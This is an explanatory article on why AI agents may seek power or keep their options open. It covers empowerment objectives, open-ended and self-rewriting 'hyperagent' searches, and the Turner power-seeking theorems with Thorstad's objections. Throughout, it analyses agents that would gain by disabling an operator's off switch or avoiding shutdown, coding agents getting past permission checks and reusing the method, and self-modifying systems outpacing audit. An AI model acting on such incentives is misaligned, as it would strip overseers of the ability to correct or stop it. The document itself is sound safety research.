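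The second policy receives that estimate as its reward, so it is trained to go where the skills have the most distinguishable results. In every training episode, the second policy runs for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. In the paper's terms, the second policy accrues power and the skills spend it.

They tested the method in simulated robotics and in a survival game.

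- **Ant** puts a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball. The robot walked to the central area and stayed there, and its skills then carried it off in different directions.
- **AntSoccer** keeps the robot, the arena and the ball, but only the ball's position counts towards empowerment. The robot went to the ball, and its skills kicked it in different directions.
- **BuilderBench** has a gripper and three cubes in a corner. The gripper moved in behind the cubes and waited, and its skills knocked them in different directions.
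- **Crafter** is a survival game with 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe or defeating a zombie. The agent received no reward for any of them and could see only part of its surroundings.

In Crafter, the agent reached 7 to 8 achievements per attempt after a billion steps of training. With the same amount of training, the best earlier methods that explore without an outside reward reached about 5.5, but those methods reward things like novelty rather than empowerment. In the robot worlds, the group compared its method with two earlier empowerment methods. Agents trained with one or both of these hardly moved in the ant worlds, and in the worlds with cubes they disturbed the cubes but did not stay close to them.

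The agent's behaviour in Crafter matters most for control. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, when enemies came at night, it put up a barrier of plants and crafting tables, which the authors call a "house". It learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

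Theorists had long predicted that empowerment would lead to gathering resources, changing the surroundings and staying alive, and all three appeared together in Crafter, a complicated world. The evidence for gathering is weaker than it looks, because Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over the agent's inventory, so the agent scored by being able to change what it was carrying. Nobody told it to collect wood, but an agent with that objective could be expected to gather materials. The building and the fighting are better evidence because neither is part of the inventory, although Ji and colleagues show the building through selected examples and do not say how often it happened.

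The number of achievements is also a poor guide to empowerment. The group tried a simpler reward for skills, which encouraged exploration but no longer gave a valid estimate of empowerment by the end of training. That version still reached more than nine achievements, so the exploration built into the training may explain some of what the agent learned.

### The score depends on what counts as the future

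The two ant experiments used the same robot and arena. When all 42 variables counted, including the robot's position and joint angles, it went to the centre of the arena. When only the ball's two coordinates counted, it went to the ball. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the world matter, and that decision largely determines what the robot does, as a goal normally would.

An early experiment by Klyubin and his colleagues made the same point with a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box. If it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. If the box was fixed, empowerment was lower in the cells next to it, because the box blocked some of the agent's moves. Seeing the box only let the agent tell apart outcomes it could already cause.

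A bad choice can also create a safety problem by rewarding harmful abilities. Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the Crafter agent's score because the agent would otherwise have been rewarded for learning to control their exact values, including by learning skills that lower its own health. An AI whose score covered a person's health or bank balance would likewise be rewarded for being able to lower either one as well as raise it.

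An operator has some control over the system through the choice of variables in the score, since the agent has no direct reason to influence a variable that is left out. The agent may still influence that variable while pursuing something else. For example, the Crafter agent killed zombies, even though they are not part of the inventory on which it was scored.

### Trivial movements can score without limit

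The measure has a different problem when positions and movements vary continuously, as they do for any robot. If an agent can set its arm to any exact angle and read the angle back without error, it can store unlimited information in the angle's infinitely many digits, so its empowerment is infinite.

Noise keeps the score finite. For a single movement with bell-curve noise, the formula is:

E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

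P is the variance of the agent's movements and N is the variance of the noise. Each time the typical size of the noise halves, empowerment rises by about one bit. A finger that twitches by a centimetre, measured by a sensor with errors a millionth of that size, scores almost 20 bits, while free choice among the 16 cells of the yard scores 4. The agent can also raise the score by making bigger movements, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so the designer has to limit their size as well.

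In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) add artificial noise to simulated worlds that have none, and interpret it as the limited precision of real sensors and motors. Ji and colleagues similarly blur their classifier's input, but they still ran into the problem. One version of their method, used on the ant with all 42 variables, scored highly from tiny movements while the robot hardly went anywhere. With a more flexible classifier in AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method.

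In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues first prove a result in empowerment's favour. Suppose a world has finitely many states, and an agent learns its goal only after it has learned its skills. If the goal is random and favours no state over any other, the average return from the agent's best skill is at least about half the information that the skills carry, once the rewards are suitably scaled and the information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Control over the future therefore prepares an agent for goals it doesn't know yet.

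The guarantee is only a minimum, so the more empowered of two states isn't necessarily the better one. The paper compares a state from which the agent can almost always reach either of two places with one from which it can aim for three places but often misses. The first state has more empowerment, but the second is better preparation for a random goal. In continuous worlds, the guarantee disappears. For any number of skills, there is a world in which the agent can tell them all apart even though they lead to nearly the same place. As the number of skills increases, empowerment grows without limit, while the benefit for any goal that varies smoothly from place to place shrinks towards zero. The link between empowerment and preparation for future goals also breaks if the likely goals concern things that the agent can't control well.

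This weakness makes some empowerment-seeking systems harmless, because a robot that spends its time twitching threatens no one. But it gives operators little reassurance, because designers treat the twitching as a fault and are getting better at removing it.

### Safer for whom?

Engineers often regard high empowerment as a safety feature. Jung and colleagues compare a highly empowered agent to a goalkeeper who waits for a penalty in the middle of the goal, best placed to go either way in an emergency. They add that for machines whose task is to stay within safe limits, failure is naturally a state of zero empowerment, so an agent that increases its empowerment keeps itself running. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, use empowerment to keep a pendulum balanced upright, a simple stand-in for walking and standing. Christov-Moore,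 Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make the general claim that more empowerment means, on average, a better chance of avoiding death.

These claims are all about the agent's own safety, and even about that they are only roughly true. Suppose that anything in the yard has a 40% chance of being switched off within the horizon, whatever it does. An agent there can still choose among 16 cells if it survives, so its empowerment is 60% of 4 bits, or 2.4 bits. The pen is perfectly safe but gives only 2 bits, so an agent that went wherever its empowerment was highest would choose the yard.

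An off switch's effect on an agent's empowerment depends on who controls it. If an agent in the yard could switch itself off, it would have a seventeenth option, and its empowerment would rise slightly, to 4.09 bits. If the operator holds the switch and uses it 10% of the time for reasons the agent can't influence, the switch acts as noise, and empowerment falls to 3.6 bits. The agent would then gain 0.4 bits by disabling the switch. If the operator used the switch only in response to particular actions, the agent would lose less empowerment because it could predict the outcome, but it would still lose whatever those actions led to.

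Tiomkin and colleagues show that, when actions are small, empowerment depends on how sensitive the system's future is to those actions. An upright pendulum has high empowerment because the slightest push decides which way it falls. An agent seeking empowerment would favor any position from which small actions have large effects. In a laboratory, this preference keeps a pendulum balanced, but in a company or a power grid it could lead the agent to seek the position with the most leverage over everyone else.

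There is also some evidence about how such an agent affects others who share its world. In another experiment with blocks, Salge and his co-authors gave the same drive to an agent that could climb and to one that could fly. The climber built staircases and the flyer cleared blocks out of its way. Each ended up with a world that suited it well and generally suited the other worse, though neither aimed to hinder the other. Philippe Capdepuy, whose work Salge and colleagues summarise, studied several agents that each sought their own empowerment. In some settings all did well, while in others one could gain only at another's expense.

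Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents to cooperate in the long run. They argue that a vulnerable agent in an unpredictable world has more futures open to it if others stay capable and willing to help, so a far-sighted agent would protect those others. They accept that agents who see control as something to compete for may restrict others for short-term gain, but consider this frequently self-defeating. The argument is plausible for agents that need each other, but weaker for an AI that can repair and supply itself. Even an AI that depends on its operator, and so benefits from keeping the operator healthy, busy and well informed, could have more empowerment if the operator could not turn it off.

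An AI that seeks empowerment is hard to control because it tries to increase its own options rather than people's. Some researchers therefore propose making human empowerment the AI's goal. Others would measure an AI's empowerment from outside and use it as a warning sign.

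## Open-ended search without a fixed goal

Biological evolution has no target, yet it has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. Some AI researchers want to build systems that likewise keep producing new designs, programs or skills without a target. Such a system has no set task, so an operator can't check its work against one, as is usually possible with other systems. Unlike an empowerment-seeking system, it is not rewarded for having options.

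### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of artifacts it produces both novel and learnable. These artifacts may be aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program.

After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E averages over chance. The system is novel if:

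for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, an observer who stopped learning at any point would always have a still less predictable artifact ahead. The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, the more of the sequence the observer has seen, the better the observer predicts any given later artifact.

The simplest pattern that meets both conditions is a loss equal to the number of steps between the last artifact seen and the one predicted. After seeing 10 artifacts, the observer has a loss of 5 for the 15th and 10 for the 20th. The loss is higher for the later artifact, so the system is novel. After 14 artifacts, the loss for the 20th has fallen to 6, so the system is also learnable.

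The observer must choose a loss without knowing anything about the system, and that choice determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers would try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts.

### Television noise, chess and evolution

A television that shows random noise fails the test for open-endedness. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so an observer who stops learning predicts all later frames equally badly. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the system is no longer learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

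Like the plain noise, a finished chess engine is not open-ended, because an observer who had fully modelled its play would have nothing left to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues used this reasoning in 2024 to argue that language models trained on a fixed dataset were not open-ended.

An engine that is still improving through self-play is different if each new version counts as an artifact. The main example is the Go program AlphaGo, whose successor AlphaZero also learned chess. Professionals could not predict AlphaGo's winning moves but played better after studying them. An oracle that knew perfect play and judged each version by its win rate would find nothing new. An average player would stop learning from the engine once its style became too strange. The same engine can therefore be open-ended for an expert but not for the oracle or the average player.

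Even an open-ended search can leave large gaps. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. An operator can't assume a system that keeps finding new things has found its own obvious weaknesses.

Hughes and colleagues allow any kind of observer partly so that their definition can cover evolution. A naturalist who knew only single-celled life would find worms hard to predict and whales harder. Fossils of early mammals also help to predict later mammals. But evolution may fail the strict test of learnability, because another ten million years of watching dinosaurs could have made the naturalist worse at predicting what lived after the dinosaurs died out. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker test, which allows a longer history to make predictions worse in rare cases. Evolution is more likely to pass that test.

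Open-endedness can also be defined up to a time horizon, since no real observer watches forever. For example, AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that a system could be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. They instead measure the minimum knowledge an agent needs about its environment to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards for which this minimum grows at a steady rate.

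An environment with 16 actions does not qualify, because 4 bits are always enough to identify the best one. An endless row of switches can qualify if each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward, averaging −1, so that only about one in six is worth turning on. The agent can always gain by finding more good switches. The objection matters for safety because a system that produces endless novelty without gaining ability is much less of a threat.

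### Novelty depends on the observer

Unlike an agent's options, which depend on what it can do, its novelty depends on what somebody else has already seen. Suppose the gate is open on the map of the pen, corridor and yard, and the agent scores a point for each cell an observer has not yet seen it enter. If it looks only one step ahead, the off state is worth as much as any other cell. If it looks two to four steps ahead, it avoids the off state but has no preference between the pen and the corridor. If it looks five or more steps ahead, it takes the corridor, which leads to 19 new cells, while the pen has only four.

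An empowerment maximiser stays in the first corridor cell, but the novelty seeker walks on into the yard and visits every cell. After that, it has nothing left to gain and would lose nothing by being switched off. In a world too large to explore fully, it would never reach that point.

If a new observer took over, every cell would count as new again, even though the agent's options would be the same. So whoever chooses the observer has some control over the search. Developers often build a stand-in for the human observer into the system, such as a language model that predicts which results people would find interesting. Their control then depends on how accurate the stand-in is.

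### What the designer wants and what the search rewards

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels to explain why open-ended search is hard to steer.

- **The ideal objective** is the outcome the designer has in mind, which normally includes not causing harm.
- **The explicit incentives** are what actually drives the search, such as a reward for novelty.
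- **The agent incentives** are what the agents produced by the search pursue, if those agents can learn for themselves.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

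They illustrate the levels by treating evolution as if its ideal objective were to create beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Humans then acquired their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to serve reproduction fairly well. Now people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

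Ecoffet and colleagues consider much of this divergence good because it includes love, justice and creativity, which would look like waste to anyone who cared only about reproduction. They suggest that designers might even want their agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. But a designer who had wanted humans to have as many descendants as possible would have lost control of them. Whether outgrowing an incentive is good depends on what replaces it. They mention the possibility that rational agents would converge on objective moral truths, if there are any, but do not rely on it.

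This indirectness creates a tension between creativity and control. The paper compares two societies. One lets its scientists study anything and share everything, so it may make rapid progress but also publish the recipe for a new weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and whom they tell, which prevents some accidents but also prevents many discoveries. A search also has trouble avoiding dangerous results that it hasn't yet identified. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether a search can find many new robot behaviours without trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.

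The record from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without reducing the pests they were meant to control. The breeders chose the parents of every generation, while nobody could direct the toads after their release. This suggests operators will have more control if they keep choosing which products of a search survive. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

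### How long a safety certificate lasts

In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition of open-endedness based on novelty and learnability and apply it to safety testing. They argue that finding an open-ended system's current output safe does not show that its later, more novel output will be safe.

Let Mₜ be the observer's model of the system after t artifacts, and h(A) the harm that artifact A would do. The estimated risk is Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ], and an artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no more than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that:

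Rₜ(A at time t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at time t*) > ε

Suppose a system designs one new chemical a day, and the reviewers' estimate of the risk rises by 0.002 for each day they look ahead. With a threshold of 0.01, designs up to five days ahead pass, but the design six days ahead fails with a risk of 0.012. The certificate is still useful, but it expires after five designs. Because the system is learnable, reviewers who study tomorrow's design can extend it by another day. At 100 designs a day, with the same rise in risk per design, the certificate would last 72 minutes.

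This example assumes that less predictable designs are more dangerous, which does not follow from the definition of open-endedness. A system that composed ever stranger chess problems could remain novel and learnable forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a parallel formula for alignment, which replaces harm with distance from human values. The argument holds only if some of the unforeseeable outputs would do serious damage. That is plausible for a system that designs chemicals or writes software, but less so for one whose outputs nobody can act on.

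The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which reviewers approve a design and only later learn that it is dangerous. Both of its risk estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so it describes reviewers who can already tell that the later design looks too risky and could decline to approve it. If they instead estimate a risk of 0.002 for every future design, and learn on the sixth day that the true figure for that day's design is 0.03, they have approved something dangerous, but this doesn't count as a failure under the formula. A better condition would compare the original estimate with a later, better-informed one.

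### Are the risks different in kind?

Sheth and colleagues name seven risks that they claim differ in kind from the risks of systems with a bounded task. Most of the seven look less distinctive when compared with the problems of ordinary systems.

| Risk | Why Sheth and colleagues expect it | In systems with a fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Later artifacts are harder to predict by definition | Weaker, because a known objective gives some guide to behaviour |
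| Creativity at the cost of control | Guidance goes out of date as the system gains skills | Weaker while the task and the system stay the same |
| Misalignment | Values enter through the search itself and can drift | Present, often through a badly chosen objective |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so results are hard to reproduce or explain | Present in long-running agents |
| Wasted resources | Useful results are rare and nobody knows when they will come | Present in any large search |
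| Social harm | Novelty may arrive faster than people can understand it or assign responsibility | Present with any fast-moving technology |
| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety cannot all be at their highest | Present wherever safety checks take time |

The paper's example of wasted resources is FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a better method for packing items into bins, although that search had a fixed task. The paper also presents the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety as unavoidable, but does not prove it. A better sandbox might improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

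They accept that real systems lie on a continuum, and that partly adaptive ones share several of the risks in a weaker form. Their evidence from deployed products comes from these partly adaptive systems. In one incident, an agent began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. The agent was still pursuing its task, and the failure did not depend on a search for novelty.

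Their strongest argument is about systems that change after testing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that each get past a permission check to finish a job. One agent keeps no record of how it did this. The other saves the method as a reusable skill, gets a high score for it and uses it again, and a model trained on its work may learn to do the same. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that behaviour that is safe in one interaction may not be safe when an agent reuses it with more authority. Yet current evaluation frameworks assess agents at a single point in time, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

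This can happen in any agent whose memory affects its later behaviour, even if the agent is not open-ended. Open-endedness makes the problem worse because the changes have no stopping point, but the difference is mostly one of degree. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the failures found so far do not necessarily show risk building up over repeated rounds of self-improvement.

### Hyperagents

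In most systems called open-ended, people still choose the tests. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can rewrite a large part of itself. A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program's code, including the meta agent's own.

Each run begins with one simple hyperagent in an archive. At every iteration, an outer program picks parents from the archive, and each parent writes a modified copy of itself. The copies are tested, and those that work join the archive. A hyperagent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to s/(1 + n), where s rises with its test score and n is the number of working copies it has already produced. A hyperagent with three working copies has a quarter of the chance of one with the same score and no working copies. This weighting spreads the search over more branches.

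- **What it may rewrite:** its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and order of work, and how often it calls the language model it runs on.
- **What stays fixed:** the language model itself, the tasks, the tests, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers. After 100 iterations, the median accuracy of the best agents on papers held back for testing had risen from 0 to 71%. The starting score exaggerates the gain, since the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. In runs without an archive, where each new version replaced the last, the median stayed at 0.

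The meta agents had also become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from those runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the meta agents from changing. Within 50 iterations, the transferred meta agents produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original meta agent made no progress in the median run. Hyperagents had written a tool for tracking their scores and a memory for lessons from earlier versions without being asked to.

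Despite this freedom, the system had a fixed goal, which was to score well on its tests. Its improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the tasks and tests never changed. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, the system was open-ended for a limited time at most. The people who chose the tests also chose the direction of the search, although Zhang and colleagues warn that such a system may learn to exploit what a test fails to measure.

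In a further trial, the researchers let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random. In every run, the hyperagents replaced it within the first few iterations with a rule that balanced high scores against exploration. The average test score over two tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.53 with the researchers' own rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. Lifting the constraint brought no clear benefit over the researchers' carefully designed rule.

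Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxing may become strained or infeasible. Their experiments did not reach that point. The hyperagents ran in sandboxes without general internet access, and the researchers logged every change and kept the underlying model frozen. But if a system rewrote itself faster than reviewers could read the changes, any approval they gave would apply only to an earlier version.

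The researchers themselves are pushing to loosen the remaining constraints. They describe the fixed tasks, tests and selection rule as limits on progress, even though keeping them fixed makes the experiments safer. As future work, they propose letting such systems modify the search loop and the tests, then the computing environment and eventually the hardware. If a system could rewrite its own tests, people would lose their main control over the direction of its search.

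## Keeping options open as a means to other goals

Most AI systems aren't rewarded for having options, but many researchers expect capable ones to keep their options open anyway, because options help with almost any task. A robot that fetches parcels and a robot that counts birds both do better if they stay charged and switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, and he lists survival, resources and better technology among the means that serve most goals. Other researchers have since proved mathematical versions of it. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from them about real machines.

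### Formal power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is to an agent whose goal is unknown. They treat a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number, and average over many such functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the largest return the agent could expect from state s under a given goal, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a sum over time into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. Under this definition, an action seeks power if it leads to states with more formal power than the alternative does.

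The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, the off state has the most power. A common neutral choice is to draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can pick freely among n states and stay in the best one then gets an average reward of n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

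Formal power often ranks states in the same order as empowerment, which is the amount of information that an agent's actions can send into its future. However, empowerment measures only what the agent can bring about at one chosen moment. A counterexample from Turner and colleagues works like a choice of meals. Suppose two towns each offer two lunches and two dinners. In one town, each lunch comes with its own fixed dinner, while in the other a visitor can combine them freely. In both towns, the visitor has two possible outcomes at lunchtime and two at dinnertime, so empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But only free combination guarantees that the visitor can have both their favourite lunch and their favourite dinner. If the meals have random values between 0 and 1, the best available lunch and dinner are together worth 1.33 on average with free combination and 1.23 with fixed pairs.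 Formal power reflects this difference, and Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment defined over whole paths might do so too.

### Random goals in the small world

Suppose every cell on the map of the pen, corridor and yard has a random reward, the gate is open, and the discount factor is close to 1. The agent's total discounted reward then depends almost entirely on where it ends up. It can stay in any cell except the start room, so it goes to whichever of the other 24 has the highest reward and stays there.

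| Where the best cell lies | Gate open | Gate locked |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | 16 in 24 | Out of reach |
| Pen | 4 in 24 | 4 in 8 |
| Corridor | 3 in 24 | 3 in 8 |
| Off state | 1 in 24 | 1 in 8 |

With the gate open, the agent takes the corridor for 19 goals in 24. It does not value options in themselves, but the cell it most prefers probably lies in the largest region. Locking the gate triples the share of goals for which the off state is best, because it removes alternatives without changing the agent's preferences.

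With a shorter horizon, the corridor loses its advantage. The next table gives the formal power of each place with the gate open.

| Discount factor | Pen | Near end of corridor | Yard | Off state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Close to 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

As with empowerment, the pen's score is the same at every horizon, while the corridor's score rises as the agent gives more weight to the distant yard. The corridor scores higher than the pen once the discount factor exceeds about 0.76, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly four steps.

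Short-sighted agents also avoid the off state less often. An agent that counts only the next reward chooses the door to the adjoining cell with the highest reward. If each of the three doors leads to a single cell, this agent chooses the off state for a third of goals, compared with 1 in 24 for an agent that looks far ahead.

Simulated mazes with random rewards show the same effect on a larger scale. A short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.01, has about the same formal power at every junction, less in the passages between them and least at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, power is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions may offer the same number of immediate moves, but an agent at the central one can reach any cell within 7 steps, while an agent at the other needs at least 10 to reach a far corner. Only the far-sighted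 agent has much reason to prefer the central junction. Far-sighted agents with different goals may therefore want to occupy the same few places.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues take any goal, meaning any assignment of numbers to states, and shuffle the numbers among the states in every possible way. They say one action is better than another for "most" goals if it does better under at least as many shuffles as the alternative does. Their main results do not need random rewards.

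They prove that a state with more options tends to give an agent more power. More precisely, if relabeling the states can match everything an agent could do from state B with something it could do from state A, then A gives the agent at least as much power as B for most goals, at every discount factor. The yard and the pen meet this condition because every route around the pen's four cells has a counterpart among the yard's sixteen.

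Their theorem about actions is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the agent can enter each region only through its own action. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, then going to the larger region is optimal for most goals, again at every discount factor. The proof pairs each goal that favours the smaller region with a different goal that favours the larger one, by swapping the rewards of the smaller region's states with those of their counterparts, so the smaller region can't be the better choice for most goals.

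The choice between the pen and the corridor does not meet this condition, because in the corridor the agent must walk several steps before it reaches a cell from which it can move freely among four others. The pen can therefore have more power at short horizons. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues also prove a result that counts only the places where the agent could end up, regardless of how long it takes to get there. By this count, the corridor leads to 19 final cells and the pen to four.

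The long-run result also covers shutdown. Most goals do not make the off state the best place to end up, just as they do not favor any particular cell in the yard. An agent can pass through a yard cell on its way to somewhere better, but the off state leads nowhere else, so a far-sighted agent tends to avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues give Pac-Man as an example. If someone kept the game's rules but replaced its scoring with an arbitrary goal, avoiding the nearest ghost would still usually be optimal, because the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive.

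More power is not always the better choice, however. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach any of three final states, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has a formal power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but going to the first is optimal for only a third of random goals, because it is a longer route for the others.

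The theorems assume a world with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe, and an agent that follows the best possible policy, which real systems almost never do. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that fall short of the best policy. These procedures must be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner also proves that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises as more power is at stake. Useful training methods are often retargetable because developers want to use the same method for many tasks, so the results are harder to dismiss as facts about ideal agents.

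### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but denies that they support the fear that AI will seize control from humanity. Much of his case consists of separating three claims that people often run together:

- **Useful:** certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- **Pursued:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
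- **Catastrophic:** agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

An agent does not necessarily pursue something useful, because the pursuit might damage other things it cares about. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would be useful to most people, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Gallow also rejects the reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

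Even an agent that pursues power may want only a little, just as most people seek a salary but very few seek control of the world. The theorems don't establish how much power an agent will seek or what it will sacrifice to get it. They apply most directly to avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also gather resources at others' expense. As Thorstad observes, resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try to do so.

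Thorstad also questions what we can learn from shuffling goals. Suppose a man would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out well. His upbringing and ability to learn made the swapped values unlikely. Training doesn't pick an AI's goal by shuffling numbers either. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about a system's designers, when the question is what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

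This objection is right that the map doesn't show that a real AI has a 23 in 24 chance of avoiding shutdown. But training is less reassuring than a good upbringing if developers can't reliably tell which goal a system has learned. Training shapes behaviour through rewards, and the system may learn a goal that merely coincided with those rewards. Thorstad replies that modern language models understand human values much better than the simple agents in which researchers first saw such failures. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it said no, for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the problem, but weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it were able to act.

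Whether an AI system that seeks fewer constraints would cause a catastrophe also matters less to an operator than to someone estimating the risk of human extinction. A warehouse robot that blocks its off switch to finish a shift is hard to control even if it never tries to rule anyone. Operators can face this kind of trouble whenever a system seeks fewer constraints, even if the result isn't catastrophic.

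### The Dreamland problem

One of Thorstad's objections uses the theorems to argue against the conclusion usually drawn from them. In his example, designers replace the single off state with a large set of states called Dreamland. An agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland, and each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

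On the small map, replacing the off state with 100 such cells leaves the agent with 123 places to stay: 100 in Dreamland, 19 in the corridor and yard, and 4 in the pen. If the rewards are random, the best place is in Dreamland for 81% of goals. At long horizons, Dreamland has a formal power of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the near end of the corridor. Dreamland also contains a relabelled copy of every route through the pen, or through the corridor and yard, so the theorem about actions applies in its favour at every discount factor.

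Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Operators could then easily make AI safe by giving every system a large, harmless place to retire to. Or defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them equally. If all 100 cells share one reward, Dreamland is the best place for only 1 goal in 24, the same share as the off state it replaced. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up the style of argument that produced the result about shutdown. If merging similar states is allowed, little follows from shutdown being a single state.

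The same reasoning applies to the rest of the map. If an agent doesn't care which yard cell it stands in, the yard should count only once. Merging the pen's cells and the corridor's cells in the same way leaves four places to end up, and the off state is then best for one goal in four. The off state's share can be 1 in 24 or 1 in 4, depending on how one groups the cells, and the theorems provide no rule for grouping them. Counts of reachable states and path entropy have the same weakness.

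A better reply is that developers want their systems to do useful work. If a system kept retiring to Dreamland, its developer would go on training it until it preferred to work. Training would replace a random goal with one that ranks some state outside Dreamland above every state inside it and above being switched off. An agent with such a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, however many cells the map contains. But this reply relies on a fact about how people choose goals for machines, while the theorems were meant to work without any such fact. It also shows only that the agent has some reason to avoid shutdown, which other things it values could outweigh.

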